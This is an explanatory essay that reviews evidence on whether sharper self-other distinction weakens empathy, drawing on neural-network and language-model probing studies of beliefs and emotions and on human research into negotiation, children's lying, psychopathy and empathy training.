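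Another problem is that much of the sharing may have come from how the game was encoded. In the input, a hopping Frog is a 4 and a hopping Toad is a 5, but either player in distress is a 9. A unit that just added the two players' digits would give 9 when neither player was in distress, 13 when Toad was, 14 when Frog was, and 18 when both were. The activity of the four shared units follows the same order and is by far the highest when both players are in distress. Giving each player its own digit for distress would test whether a network develops a shared signal by itself.

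### Do oversized networks memorise instead?

Wyrick suggests that a network with much more capacity than its task requires can store individual cases, like a lookup table, so it doesn't need shared representations. Millidge's argument about storage implies something similar. If networks share concepts because duplicates take up space, there is less pressure to share them when a network has plenty of space.

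The examples in the dissertation don't support the memorising hypothesis well. Five snapshots with a high index had errors between 0.054 and 0.059 on positions held back from training, while five with a low index had errors between 0.077 and 0.081. Memorising can also cause high error on new positions, but the low-index networks had probably just learnt less, since they had been through the training data only one to six times. They did have more hidden units (20 to 33, compared with 10 to 22), as the hypothesis predicts, but they also tended to have more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate size.

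These networks were also too small to be a good test. Even the largest, with three layers of 50 units, would have only about 10,000 parameters, so it could hardly have stored six million positions one by one.

How the index changed during training may be more informative. It peaked early, around when the error first fell below 0.06, then declined steadily while the network kept improving. The sceptics would expect roughly this pattern, which also resembles the two-weight model, where the value of other people's meals fades with experience. Wyrick sees the peak as the stage when the network most needs flexible, shared representations.

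However, the index can fall without any loss of shared content. Some units may have come to respond more differently to Frog and Toad while others still carried the common signal. The index also depends on how active the units are. Doubling every hidden unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights would leave the network's actions unchanged but double the index for its hidden units. A distress detector trained on Frog's cases and tested on Toad's at each snapshot would be a better measure of whether the content was separating.

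### Reading a character's beliefs

Language models offer a harder test because they have to keep track of many people. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, short stories such as one about a barista called Noor. Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. She sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story is followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk."

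The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it. They applied the probes to attention heads, the components that make up an attention layer. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. On most heads, the probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. Some heads encoded both the truth and Noor's belief, so a probe could detect whether Noor was mistaken.

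Changing this activity also changed the model's answers. Mistral had answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true, but only 33% when it was false. When the researchers added a direction to the activity that represented "the character believes this, but it is false", accuracy rose to 66% on false beliefs and fell to 85% on true ones. Adding a direction for the character's belief alone didn't help, so the improvement seems to depend on the contrast between her belief and the facts.

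*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, interprets such results as a sign that models represent the distinction between self and other. That seems too strong, because the "self" in these experiments is a reader who knows everything in the story, so its beliefs always match what is true. The probes show that a model can separate what a character believes from what is true, but not that it treats the truth as its own point of view. The experiments also don't give anyone something to gain or lose.

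Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, ran similar tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion. A probe could detect whether a statement was true with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model, so size made little difference. The character's belief became easier to detect as the models grew. With only two possible answers, accuracy reached about 60% in the largest Pythia model and 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2.

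Training affected accuracy as well as size. The researchers attribute the gap between the two families to training data, as Llama-2 had learnt from nearly seven times as much text. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions raised accuracy by up to 29%, and a fine-tuned Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters did better than an untuned one with 13 billion.

Probes also became worse at reading a character's belief when the researchers put random text before the statement or added an irrelevant statement, though they could still read the truth about 95% of the time or better. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, a later version of the study, added control tasks and again found that larger and fine-tuned models represent others' beliefs better.

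These results suggest that ownership information improves as models grow, at least for beliefs. They don't show that the content separates, since a probe in the toy example could read the owner perfectly whether or not the two kinds of pain shared a unit.

### Whose emotion is it?

Emotions are more relevant to the argument about empathy, but unlike a single pain unit, they require a network to have some way to connect each feeling to the person who has it. If Anna is calm and Ben is afraid, switching on "calm", "afraid", "Anna" and "Ben" together doesn't show who feels what.

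Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer Anthropic, represents emotions. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a direction for that emotion.

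A language model has separate activity for every word, so it can use the same direction to represent an emotion in different people at different points in a text. In 16 examples about two people with different emotions, the direction for one person's emotion became active again when the text referred back to that person, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The directions were shared between people, and whose emotion a direction represented depended on where in the text it was active.

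The researchers then used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each randomly assigned an emotion. The direction for the assistant's emotion during its own turn was very similar to the direction for the human's emotion during the human's turn. So the model uses largely the same features for the current speaker's emotion, whether the speaker is the human or the assistant.

During any one turn, though, the model represented the speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion in nearly unrelated directions. It did the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters, so it seems to separate the current speaker from the other party rather than itself from everyone else.

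Spillover would therefore depend on whether the language model was reading or writing. Suppose a simple reward model had learnt from the assistant's turns that the speaker's fear is bad. It would also give a bad value to the user's fear while the language model was reading the user's message. But it would give that fear almost no value while the language model was deciding what to do and writing its reply, because the fear would then lie in a different direction. If the cosine similarity between the two directions were 0.1, for example, only a tenth of the value would carry over.

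This picture fits Tagliabue, Dung and Berg's finding that their pain direction didn't respond to the user's suffering in conversations.

The 171 emotions still relate to one another in much the same way in both sets of directions, so a more flexible reward model might learn how one set corresponds to the other. That is speculation, since the experiment had no reward model. Sofroniew and colleagues also note that the directions for the other party's emotion seem to partly reflect how the speaker might react to it, so they may not represent that emotion alone.

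Such a reaction can differ from the other person's feeling. The researchers tried eight messages where they expected the reply to carry a different emotion from the user's, such as one from a user who says that AI makes her nervous. Emotion activity at the end of the message correlated at only 0.11 with activity just before the reply, and the direction for "loving" became more active in every case. The model was apparently preparing a warm answer while keeping the user's emotion distinct from the assistant's. This resembles the onlooker who turns on the cold tap, but preparing to write warm text is not the same as being concerned.

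The emotion directions affect what the model chooses. Adding the direction for "blissful" to the description of an activity raised the model's preference for that activity by an average of 212 points on a chess-style rating scale, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. A test of concern could do the same with the directions for the other party's emotions. If adding the direction for the user's distress to one option made the model avoid that option, the direction would be affecting the model's choices as well as its predictions.

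Some of this evidence may reflect word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that fixed word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context, reproduce much of the evidence that emotion concepts can be read from stories. A story about a desperate man may never use the word "desperate" but still mention his arrest, the job he lost and the wife who left him. Word associations are a less convincing explanation when a pronoun brings back a particular person's emotion, because "her" isn't associated with calm or fear. They could still explain part of the difference between speakers, since frightened people talk differently from the people answering them.

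### What a test of size would need

Millidge thought that larger models might extend empathy further or might draw finer distinctions, and the evidence so far doesn't show which is right. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he proposes that empathy depends on how well the world model captures what similar experiences have in common and on how far the reward model generalises. Greater size could help the world model capture those similarities but make the reward model generalise less.

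Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks self-other overlap as capability grows within one family of models. Bortoletto and colleagues come closest, but they measured how well a probe could read beliefs, not how much the models' representations of self and other overlapped. Carauleanu studied three language models from different families, and the work on Claude covers one model.

A proper comparison of model sizes would use models trained on the same data for the same length of time, with the same fine-tuning. The gap between Llama-2 and Pythia suggests that training data can matter as much as size. A model without fine-tuning has no assistant character to count as its "self", so researchers comparing it with a chat model might be measuring two different things. Every test should also use the same definition of "self", which has so far meant an all-knowing reader, the current speaker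 or the "you" in a prompt.

Even the smallest model must understand the prompts, or a failure of comprehension could look like a lack of overlap between self and other. Larger models have more units for a probe to use, so the probes should have the same number of inputs at every model size. The researchers could also separate the effect of size from that of competence by comparing a small model with a larger one whose training they stopped early, when both made equally good predictions.

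They could then train a reward model on each network's own outcomes and ask what value it gives to other agents' outcomes. The competing ideas predict different changes as the networks grow:

| | Detector learnt from own cases | Value given to others' pain |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy extends further | Works better on others | Moves closer to the value of own pain |
| The reward model draws finer distinctions | Still works on others | Moves towards zero |
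| Spare capacity lets the network duplicate concepts | Stops working on others | Moves towards zero |

Whose pain it is could become easier to read from a network in all three cases, so studies that measure only this can't show which case holds.

As in the two-weight model, even a very discriminating reward model might start with a lot of spillover if it had been trained only on its own outcomes. The researchers would therefore have to measure spillover before and after training the reward model on what happens when others are in pain. If larger models started with more spillover but lost it faster, both halves of Millidge's prediction would be right.

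## Do people who feel less with others bargain and deceive better?

Psychologists can test the supposed trade-off between competence and concern by asking some negotiators to think about what an opponent wants and others to empathize with him. If concern gets in the way of competence, the second group should get worse deals. People with little concern for others should also be unusually good at working out what others think, or at least at using what they learn.

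### A petrol station and a job offer

*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) reports three experiments with MBA students on negotiation courses. In the first two, pairs of students bargained over a petrol station. The buyer's upper limit was below the seller's lower limit, so no price alone could satisfy both. But the seller was planning a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. A lower price plus a job for the seller would suit them both, if they found out about each other's plans.

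In the first experiment, 24 of the 35 pairs found a deal of this kind. A week later the students filled in questionnaires about how often they consider other people's viewpoints and how sorry they feel for people in trouble. Pairs who scored higher on considering viewpoints were more likely to have made a deal, while those who scored higher on feeling sorry were slightly less likely, though the second difference could easily be chance. The first result is also shaky (p = 0.05), because the analysis used eight predictors and only 11 pairs failed to make a deal.

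The second experiment randomly gave buyers one of three instructions. The first was to concentrate on their own role. The second was to work out what the seller was thinking and what his interests were, and to imagine what they would think in his place. The third was nearly the same as the second, but about feelings instead of thoughts.

In the third experiment, a recruiter received similar instructions and had to agree on eight issues with a job candidate. The two sides wanted opposite things on two issues and the same thing on another two. On the other four, both could gain if each gave way where it cared less. For example, a bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and these values were reversed for holiday time.

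| Instruction | Petrol-station deals | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint points | Job pairs reaching the maximum (13,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on own role | 39% | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine the other's feelings | 54% | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Imagine the other's thoughts | 76% | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Thinking about the other side nearly doubled the rate of petrol-station deals compared with concentrating on one's own role, and it raised the joint points in the job negotiation by about 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect.

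The evidence that empathy made buyers worse at reaching deals is much weaker. Buyers who imagined the seller's feelings made fewer deals than those who imagined his thoughts, but more than those who concentrated on their own role. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.089 for the first). With only about 25 buyers in each group, the results are consistent with anything from a 3-point disadvantage to a 47-point advantage for imagining thoughts rather than feelings.

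The recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings look somewhat like the bicycle seller who gives some weight to her buyer's gain. The candidate gained 1,173 points and the recruiter lost 423, so the joint total rose by 750. Only the candidate's gain was statistically significant.

Galinsky and his co-authors also conclude that thinking about the candidate helped recruiters claim more for themselves. But their test held the candidate's points constant, so a recruiter could only do better if the total grew, and the test again mostly measures the size of the total. Without that adjustment, the difference between these recruiters and those who concentrated on their own role was 705 points, but individual scores varied so much that a gap this size could easily arise by chance. The experiment is good evidence that taking the other side's perspective helps people find better deals, but weak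 evidence that it helps them take a bigger share.

Perspective-taking may have helped mainly by prompting buyers to ask questions. Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* points out that people who imagine someone else's perspective draw on their own reactions and on stereotypes, which can both mislead them. A buyer could not learn just by imagining that the seller was about to go sailing. Galinsky and colleagues note that in this exercise the buyer has to draw such facts out of the seller and recognise their value, which could explain why only the buyer's perspective-taking mattered in the first experiment.

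None of the instructions asked anyone to feel less, so the experiments can't show whether unfeeling people bargain better. The experiments also treated two different things as empathy, since the questionnaire asked about concern while the instructions only asked students to imagine feelings. This confusion is common. According to McCombs School of Business' *Working Together is Easier if You Can Distinguish Perspective-Taking From Empathy*, researchers who reviewed studies of working life were struck by how many mixed up perspective-taking and empathy. One of the researchers defines empathic concern as understanding what somebody else feels, which doesn't include caring about that person.

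### When feelings decide the contest

Sellers in the petrol-station exercise rated their treatment highest, at 6.3 out of 7, when the buyer had imagined their feelings. They gave 5.7 when the buyer had imagined their thoughts and 5.0 when he had concentrated on his own role. The exercise ended after one deal, so buyers couldn't benefit from this goodwill, but they could in a contest where people choose whom to deal with.

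*When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, 2013) compared both kinds of contest. In a war game, players decided in each of several rounds whether to disarm or attack, so they had to work out what their opponent intended. Players who tended to take other people's perspectives did better, while more empathic players did no better or worse than the rest.

In the other contest described in Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder*, students had to form a coalition. They talked in groups of three, and then each secretly picked a partner for a round that paid money, needing to pick someone who had also picked them. Empathy helped more than perspective-taking here, and students told to concentrate on empathy were about twice as likely to find a match. A final study may explain this, because perspective-takers in it were more accurate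 about what other people thought, while empathisers were more accurate about what they felt.

So empathy can be a competitive skill. A student who notices which of the other two likes her has information that helps her in the game. She may also be nicer to talk to and get picked more often, which would fit Frank's argument that visible concern attracts partners. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second requires any concern for others. Galinsky and Maddux worked on both papers, so the 2013 studies extend the earlier ones but aren't an independent replication.

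The evidence that empathy can be a disadvantage is clearer in a simpler game. Galinsky and colleagues cite experiments in which Batson and Ahmad led people to empathise with their partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma. These people were more likely to cooperate even after learning that the partner had already defected, when cooperating could only lower their own payoff. They already knew what the partner had done, so understanding the partner better wouldn't have prevented the loss.

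### Teaching children to lie

Ding and colleagues tested the link between understanding other people's minds and deceiving them by teaching young children about false beliefs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes a game in which a child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child pointed to. The child won the sweet only by pointing to the wrong cup, and needed ten sweets to keep a favourite sticker. The researchers selected 42 children, all around three years old, who had pointed to the right cup all ten times.

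Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, randomly assigned young children to lessons about minds or lessons about numbers and quantities, with six sessions on alternate days. In one of the lessons about minds, a child opened a pencil box, found something else inside, and had to say what another person would expect to find there. They report that the children taught about minds began to deceive consistently, and significantly more than the others. The difference lasted more than a month.

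This is good evidence that keeping track of who believes what makes some lies possible, but not that the children came to care less. An adult had invited them to play a game that they won by pointing to the wrong cup, and doing so did the adult no harm.

The same kind of teaching can also lead children to lie to spare someone's feelings. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave nine- and ten-year-olds a gift, such as a bin bag or a crumpled piece of paper, from a woman who said she had chosen it herself. They kept 66 children who had truthfully told her they didn't like it. About half then spent four weekly lessons discussing what story characters thought and intended, while the others discussed stories about physical events.

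Two weeks after the lessons, the children received another bad gift. They scored one point for saying that they liked it and a second for backing this up in a plausible way. Those who had discussed characters' minds averaged 0.81 and the others 0.21, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. After six months, the first group averaged 0.38 and the others 0.44, and the first group had also lost its advantage in understanding the stories.

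The lessons may have taught the children how to lie as well as how minds work. In one story, a girl who wants a turn on a swing tells her friend that his mother needs him at home. In another, a rich man begs for money by pretending to be poor. The researchers left out a story about a white lie because it was too close to their test, but the children still read about people lying successfully and discussed how a character could change what someone else thinks. Improvement on the story test explained only 6.4% of the differences in how much the children lied.

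Outside the classroom, the link between theory of mind and lying is weak but consistent. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57% of children with above-average theory of mind would lie more than average, compared with 43% of the rest. According to Gao and colleagues, this meta-analysis found links of similar strength for selfish and kind lies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, tested 109 preschoolers with a version of the hide-and-seek game in which a lie earned something for somebody else. Children who understood false beliefs better told more of these lies.

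Children who understand minds better also tend to be more helpful, according to *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies by Imuta, Henry and colleagues. This is evidence against the idea that understanding minds better reduces concern for others. It is also consistent with Ackerman's text game, in which tracking beliefs improved both helping and lying.

In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Three things predicted how a child's lying developed: understanding that people want different things, understanding that somebody who hasn't looked doesn't know, and being able to hold back an impulse. Understanding false beliefs didn't predict it. This makes sense for the game with the cups, because the child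 only has to realise that the researcher doesn't know where the sweet is. The three-year-olds in the training experiment may have learnt this simpler fact from lessons designed to teach them about false beliefs.

### Mind-reading and scruples in psychopathy

People with psychopathy should be the best evidence on whether a lack of concern for others makes people think better. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by little empathy or guilt, manipulation of other people and impulsive behaviour. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) note in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* that most studies find people with psychopathy predict other people's perspectives about as well as anyone else.

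Their own experiment looked at what happens when nobody asks for a prediction. Men in prison saw a picture of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. Suppose a man can see three dots, but the figure faces a wall with only two. Most people are slower to confirm that they see three dots then than when the figure also sees three, as if its view had intruded on theirs. The higher a man's psychopathy score, the less the figure's view slowed him down. But when asked what the figure could see, even the men with psychopathy answered accurately. Baskin-Sommers interprets this to mean that they can consider other people's thoughts but only do so in pursuit of a specific goal (Medical Xpress, 2018).

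This result comes closest to showing the trade-off, since the men who were less affected by someone else's view were quicker to report their own. But the advantage is a fraction of a second in counting dots, and it may have nothing to do with understanding other minds. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project designed to repeat the test on the general public, notes that an arrow in place of the figure has had similar effects. Santos also co-wrote *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos, 2018), which found that this kind of interference was just as strong without a social partner. Gardner and Thorn, in *Submentalizing*, describe the rival explanation that the figure only draws a person's attention in one direction. If that is right, the prisoners with psychopathy may just have been good at ignoring a distraction.

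Research on sharing feelings is more consistent. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, includes a study by Lockwood and colleagues of 110 young adults. Those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's emotions less but were no worse at working out what others thought. Those with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. So people can be low in either ability without being low in the other, and being low in one didn't seem to improve the other.

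*Feeling, caring, knowing* reports a similar contrast in boys. When they imagined hurting someone to get what they wanted, boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less than other boys about what happened to the victim. They also cared less about how they themselves would feel, and reported feeling less fear. Their indifference seems to extend to themselves as well as others, which fits a shared weakness in feeling better than a sharper division between self and other. With a sharper division, one would expect them to care about their own feelings as much as other boys do.

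People who score equally well on tests of reading emotions may do so in different ways. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes two studies in which people with psychopathy or similar traits judged others' emotions as accurately as everybody else, but with unusual brain activity. They may have reasoned their way to answers that others partly felt. In at least one dataset, the callous component of psychopathy was associated with better mind-reading scores, which is a hint of an advantage, but the overall pattern is closer to normal ability than superior.

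Effort may restore some of the missing feeling. In a 2013 brain-scanning study, Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of hands touching each other affectionately or painfully. The offenders' brains responded less than other men's in regions that were active when they experienced such touches themselves. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel with the people in the films, the gap became much smaller. But Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners and concluded that imagining someone else in pain did not evoke empathy in those with the highest psychopathy scores.

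People with psychopathy may have a reputation as skilled manipulators simply because they try to manipulate others more often. Suppose two sellers both have bicycles with worn brakes and are equally good liars. Six in ten of their lies succeed, and each success earns 10. If one lies to every tenth buyer and the other lies to every buyer, then over a hundred buyers the first gains 60 and the second gains 600. Even if the first seller could read minds perfectly and her lies always worked, she would gain only 100. A fair test of skill would have both sellers lie to every buyer and count how many buyers believed each of them.

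In a 2007 study of adults, Paal and Bereczkei found no link between mind-reading ability and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others coolly for one's own ends. They had expected Machiavellian adults to be better mind-readers, but found that better mind-readers were more cooperative. A manipulator evidently needs enough theory of mind to form a plan, but most adults have that much, and most don't use it to exploit their friends.

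### Doctors and needles

Some people feel less in one setting because their job requires it. In 2007, Cheng and colleagues scanned the brains of doctors who practised acupuncture and of people without this training as both groups watched needles go into people's hands, feet and faces. The untrained group responded in brain regions that also process their own pain. The doctors responded much less in those regions and more in regions involved in controlling emotion, and they rated the needles as less painful.

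The doctors may have learnt to suppress a feeling that would have made their work harder. Somebody who winces at every needle is probably worse at placing it, so competence does seem to favour a weaker response here. But the doctors also knew from experience that acupuncture needles don't hurt much, so their lower ratings may simply have been more accurate. Showing them an injury they never see at work, such as fingers caught in a car door, would help to distinguish a general loss of feeling from better knowledge about needles.

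Neither explanation implies that the doctors cared less about their patients. The experiment measured reactions to pictures of needles, not how carefully the doctors worked or whether they stopped when a patient was in pain. A doctor who feels less distress may have more attention left for the patient, like the onlooker who turns on the cold tap instead of walking out. Another doctor may have stopped caring after years of seeing people in pain, and her brain might respond to the pictures the same way. Researchers would have to observe both doctors with their patients to tell them apart.

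### How far the trade-off holds

In a single deal or a war game, working out what an opponent wants seems to help more than feeling with him, and people who care about an opponent sometimes give up gains they could have kept. This supports the idea of a limited trade-off between attention to thoughts and attention to feelings. Which skill helps more depends on the contest, since empathy was more useful when players had to find a willing partner.

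A general trade-off between competence and concern for others has much less support. Children with a better theory of mind tend to both help and lie more, and adults with psychopathy mostly seem to judge what others are thinking about as well as other people do. On the standard questionnaires, which Galinsky's first experiment also used, people who often take others' perspectives tend to report slightly more concern for others. Callous people may simply have more freedom to use an ordinary skill.

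## Does a sharper self-other distinction weaken human empathy or make it work?

Many psychologists think human empathy depends on self-other distinction, because someone who can't tell whose pain she is feeling can't respond to it sensibly. This view is nearly the opposite of the erosion claim, according to which a mind should come to care less about other people as it gets better at telling their states from its own.

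Decety and Lamm (2006), in *Human Empathy Through the Lens of Social Neuroscience*, divide empathy into two processes. In the first, seeing another person's emotion produces a similar one in the observer, and in the second, she regulates that emotion and takes the other person's perspective. She also has to be aware that the feeling began with the other person, which lets her use it to learn about that person and can lead to empathic concern. Otherwise, the shared pain is only personal distress, which she can end by leaving as well as by helping.

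The view that empathy requires a self-other distinction is partly true by definition. If empathy means sharing a feeling while knowing that it is someone else's, no experiment could find empathy without the distinction. Experiments can only show whether people who draw the distinction better also feel more concern and help more.

Poor self-other distinction might also result from distress rather than cause it. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* describes distress as occurring when the response to someone's suffering becomes intense enough to upset the healthy distinction between self and other.

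*Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain* summarises an experiment by Lamm and colleagues in which participants watched the faces of people in pain. Sometimes they imagined how those people felt, and sometimes how they themselves would feel. Participants felt more concern when they imagined the other person's feelings and more distress when they imagined their own. The same participants thought about pain both times, so the difference seems to come from whose pain they had in mind. But they reported these feelings themselves, and they may have guessed what the researchers expected.

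A harder test is whether people help when they could leave instead. In 1981 Batson and colleagues had 44 women watch another woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and then offered them the chance to take her place. Some had read that Elaine shared their values and interests, and others that she was very different from them. When they were free to leave after two of the ten rounds, 91% of the women who thought Elaine was like them took her place, compared with 18% of the others. When they would have had to watch all ten, the figures were 82% and 64%. Batson concluded that the women who thought Elaine was like them mostly felt concern for her, which leaving wouldn't satisfy, while the others mostly felt distress. Each percentage comes from only about 11 women, but the gap when leaving was easy is very large.

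### Toddlers in front of a mirror

If empathy depends on self-other distinction, children should start helping others around the time they form an idea of themselves. The psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler tested this with toddlers of roughly 16 to 24 months. She used the mirror test, in which an adult secretly puts a spot of colour on a child's face. A child who sees the spot in a mirror and touches her own face recognises herself.

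The same toddlers saw an adult playmate become upset, for example because her teddy bear had lost an arm. Nearly all those who tried to comfort her or repair the bear had recognised themselves in the mirror. The others mostly looked puzzled, took no interest or became upset themselves. Bischof-Köhler argues that a child must see herself as a separate person before she can see that the sadness belongs to her playmate.

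However, toddlers also learn to talk and to solve simple problems at this age, and either could make them more helpful. In 2011 Roth-Hanania and colleagues also reported that babies of eight to ten months already showed some concern when others were distressed, well before most children pass the mirror test. A child may need the idea of a separate self to work out what would help, but not to be troubled by someone else's distress.

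Victoria Southgate proposed in 2020 that babies start out favouring other people's perspectives because they don't yet represent their own. In her account, as children form a representation of themselves, their own perspective begins to compete with other people's, and the bias towards others fades.

A 2023 experiment by Manea, Southgate and colleagues supports the first part of this proposal. Babies saw an object in one place while another person was watching, then in a different place after that person stopped watching. Eight-month-olds expected the object to be where the person had seen it, but twelve-month-olds didn't.

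This is the closest parallel in human development to the erosion claim, because other people's perspectives lose influence as a self forms. But the experiment measured memory for an object's location, not concern for others. The bias also disappeared about half a year before most children recognise themselves in a mirror, so the self-representation that the mirror test detects probably didn't cause the loss. The toddlers' helping appeared after the bias was gone, so a child can apparently stop giving priority to what others see and still become more helpful to people who are sad.

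### Guessing someone's feelings from one's own

Adults can still project their own feelings onto others. *How Much of Me Do I See in Other Minds?* gives the example of someone thrilled to cross a rope bridge with a companion who is terrified of heights. She may care about her companion a great deal and still fail to help, because she doesn't notice the fear.

Silani and colleagues measured this error, called emotional egocentricity bias, in *Right Supramarginal Gyrus Is Crucial to Overcome Emotional Egocentricity Bias* (2013). Two people each felt a pleasant or unpleasant material on the hand while looking at a matching picture, then judged how the other person felt. Someone feeling soft fur tended to underestimate how unpleasant slime felt to her partner. The right supramarginal gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain's side surface, was more active when the two experiences differed.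 When the researchers disrupted this region with magnetic pulses, people projected more of their own feelings onto their partners.

*Age-related differences in function and structure of rSMG* (Steinbeis, Bernhardt and Singer, 2014) found that children projected more than adults, and had less activity in the rSMG and weaker coordination between it and a prefrontal region. *New paper on human emotional egocentricity published in Neurobiology of Aging* (University of Vienna) reports that older adults project more than young adults and adolescents. In that study, the rSMG's connections with areas that process touch partly accounted for the age difference, while activity within the rSMG itself mattered less.

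So people seem to need some brain machinery to keep their own feelings out of their estimates of someone else's. This is what the first section called ownership information. But the experiments measured how accurately people judged a feeling, not whether they wanted to do anything about it, and someone who wanted to be cruel would need that accuracy too.

### Training people not to copy

People tend to copy movements they see. Santiesteban, White and colleagues (2012) used this tendency in *Training social cognition* to train self-other distinction without mentioning thoughts or feelings. Some participants saw a hand lift a finger and had to lift the same one. Others had to lift a different finger, which required them to keep their own intended movement apart from the one they saw. A third group practised holding back responses in a task without imitation.

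A day later, the people who had practised not copying were better at seeing a scene from someone else's viewpoint, and the other two groups did not improve. But practising not copying didn't raise scores on a theory-of-mind test, so the benefit may not extend to every kind of understanding.

De Guzman, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Self–other control processes in social cognition*, used similar training and measured empathy. Their first experiment measured how activity in the pathway from the brain to the muscles changed in response to someone else's pain, and their second used a questionnaire. Practice at not copying increased both measures. This is the most direct evidence that improving self-other distinction can strengthen empathy. But the participants may simply have learnt to pay more attention to other people's bodies, because doing the opposite of what a hand does requires watching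 it closely.

A later study didn't find the effect on empathy. In *Monkey Do, Monkey See?*, Ducret, Chabanat and colleagues (2025) trained 76 adults, roughly twice as many as in the earlier experiments, for about four minutes. Half imitated an actor as if looking in a mirror, raising their right hand when the actor facing them raised her left. The other half used the same hand as the actor, which was harder because they had to work out her left and right from her position.

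The second group was then about 89 milliseconds faster at saying whether an object was on another person's left or right, with an uncertainty range from almost 0 to 177 milliseconds. The two groups made about the same number of mistakes. They scored 32.4 and 31.8 on the questionnaire's scale of empathic concern, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ducret and colleagues suggest that sharing a feeling may not require the self-other distinction that taking a perspective does. They also used a different questionnaire and a milder form of training, so their result doesn't refute de Guzman's. Training to resist imitation also seems to help preschoolers take others' perspectives, according to *Imitation inhibition training enhances perspective taking in preschoolers*, which tested 47 children. But the evidence that such training increases empathy comes mainly from de Guzman's two experiments.

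### Less generous and less patient

For *Brain stimulation reveals crucial role of overcoming self-centeredness in self-control* (2016), Soutschek, Ruff and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a region that helps people take other perspectives and lies close to the one in Silani's experiment. People then shared less money with others, as Scientific American reported, and more often took a small amount of cash immediately instead of waiting for a larger one. If the erosion claim were right, we would expect people to become kinder when they find it harder to separate themselves from others.

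According to *Thinking about others and the future*, the disruption also strengthened people's bias towards their own viewpoint in a visual test. People with a stronger bias tended to be more impatient. Soutschek's explanation, quoted by the University of Zurich, is that the brain may represent one's future self much as it represents another person. In both cases, the person has to set aside what she wants now.

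In *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2020) repeated the patience part of the earlier experiment and compared the effect of disrupting the junction with that of stimulation at the top of the head. Disrupting the junction again made people less willing to wait, especially over longer delays, and reduced the brain's processing of future events compared with past ones. This study had no sharing task, so it strengthens the evidence about patience more than the evidence about generosity.

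Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing the Difference in Decision Making for Oneself and for Others*, used a weak electric current to try to make the same region more excitable. Participants chose between a more valuable and a less valuable item, each with some chance of being won. When the more valuable item was at least as likely to be won as the other, the current made people more likely to choose it for someone else than for themselves. This widened the difference between their choices for self and other, in the other person's favour.

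None of these methods acts on self-other distinction alone. The temporoparietal junction also helps to redirect attention, and a person who finds it hard to think beyond her immediate situation will neglect both a stranger and her own retirement. Still, people can't give weight to interests they don't bring to mind, and the results are hard to explain if a sharper distinction directly reduces generosity.

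### Kidney donors and shared pain

The best evidence that self-other overlap goes with altruism comes from people who give a kidney to a stranger, which fewer than 350 Americans do each year. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2018) compared 25 of these donors with 27 similar people in *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress*. The donors' responses to their own pain and to a stranger's pain overlapped more in the anterior insula, a region that responds to pain and strong feelings, and so did their responses to waiting for pain.

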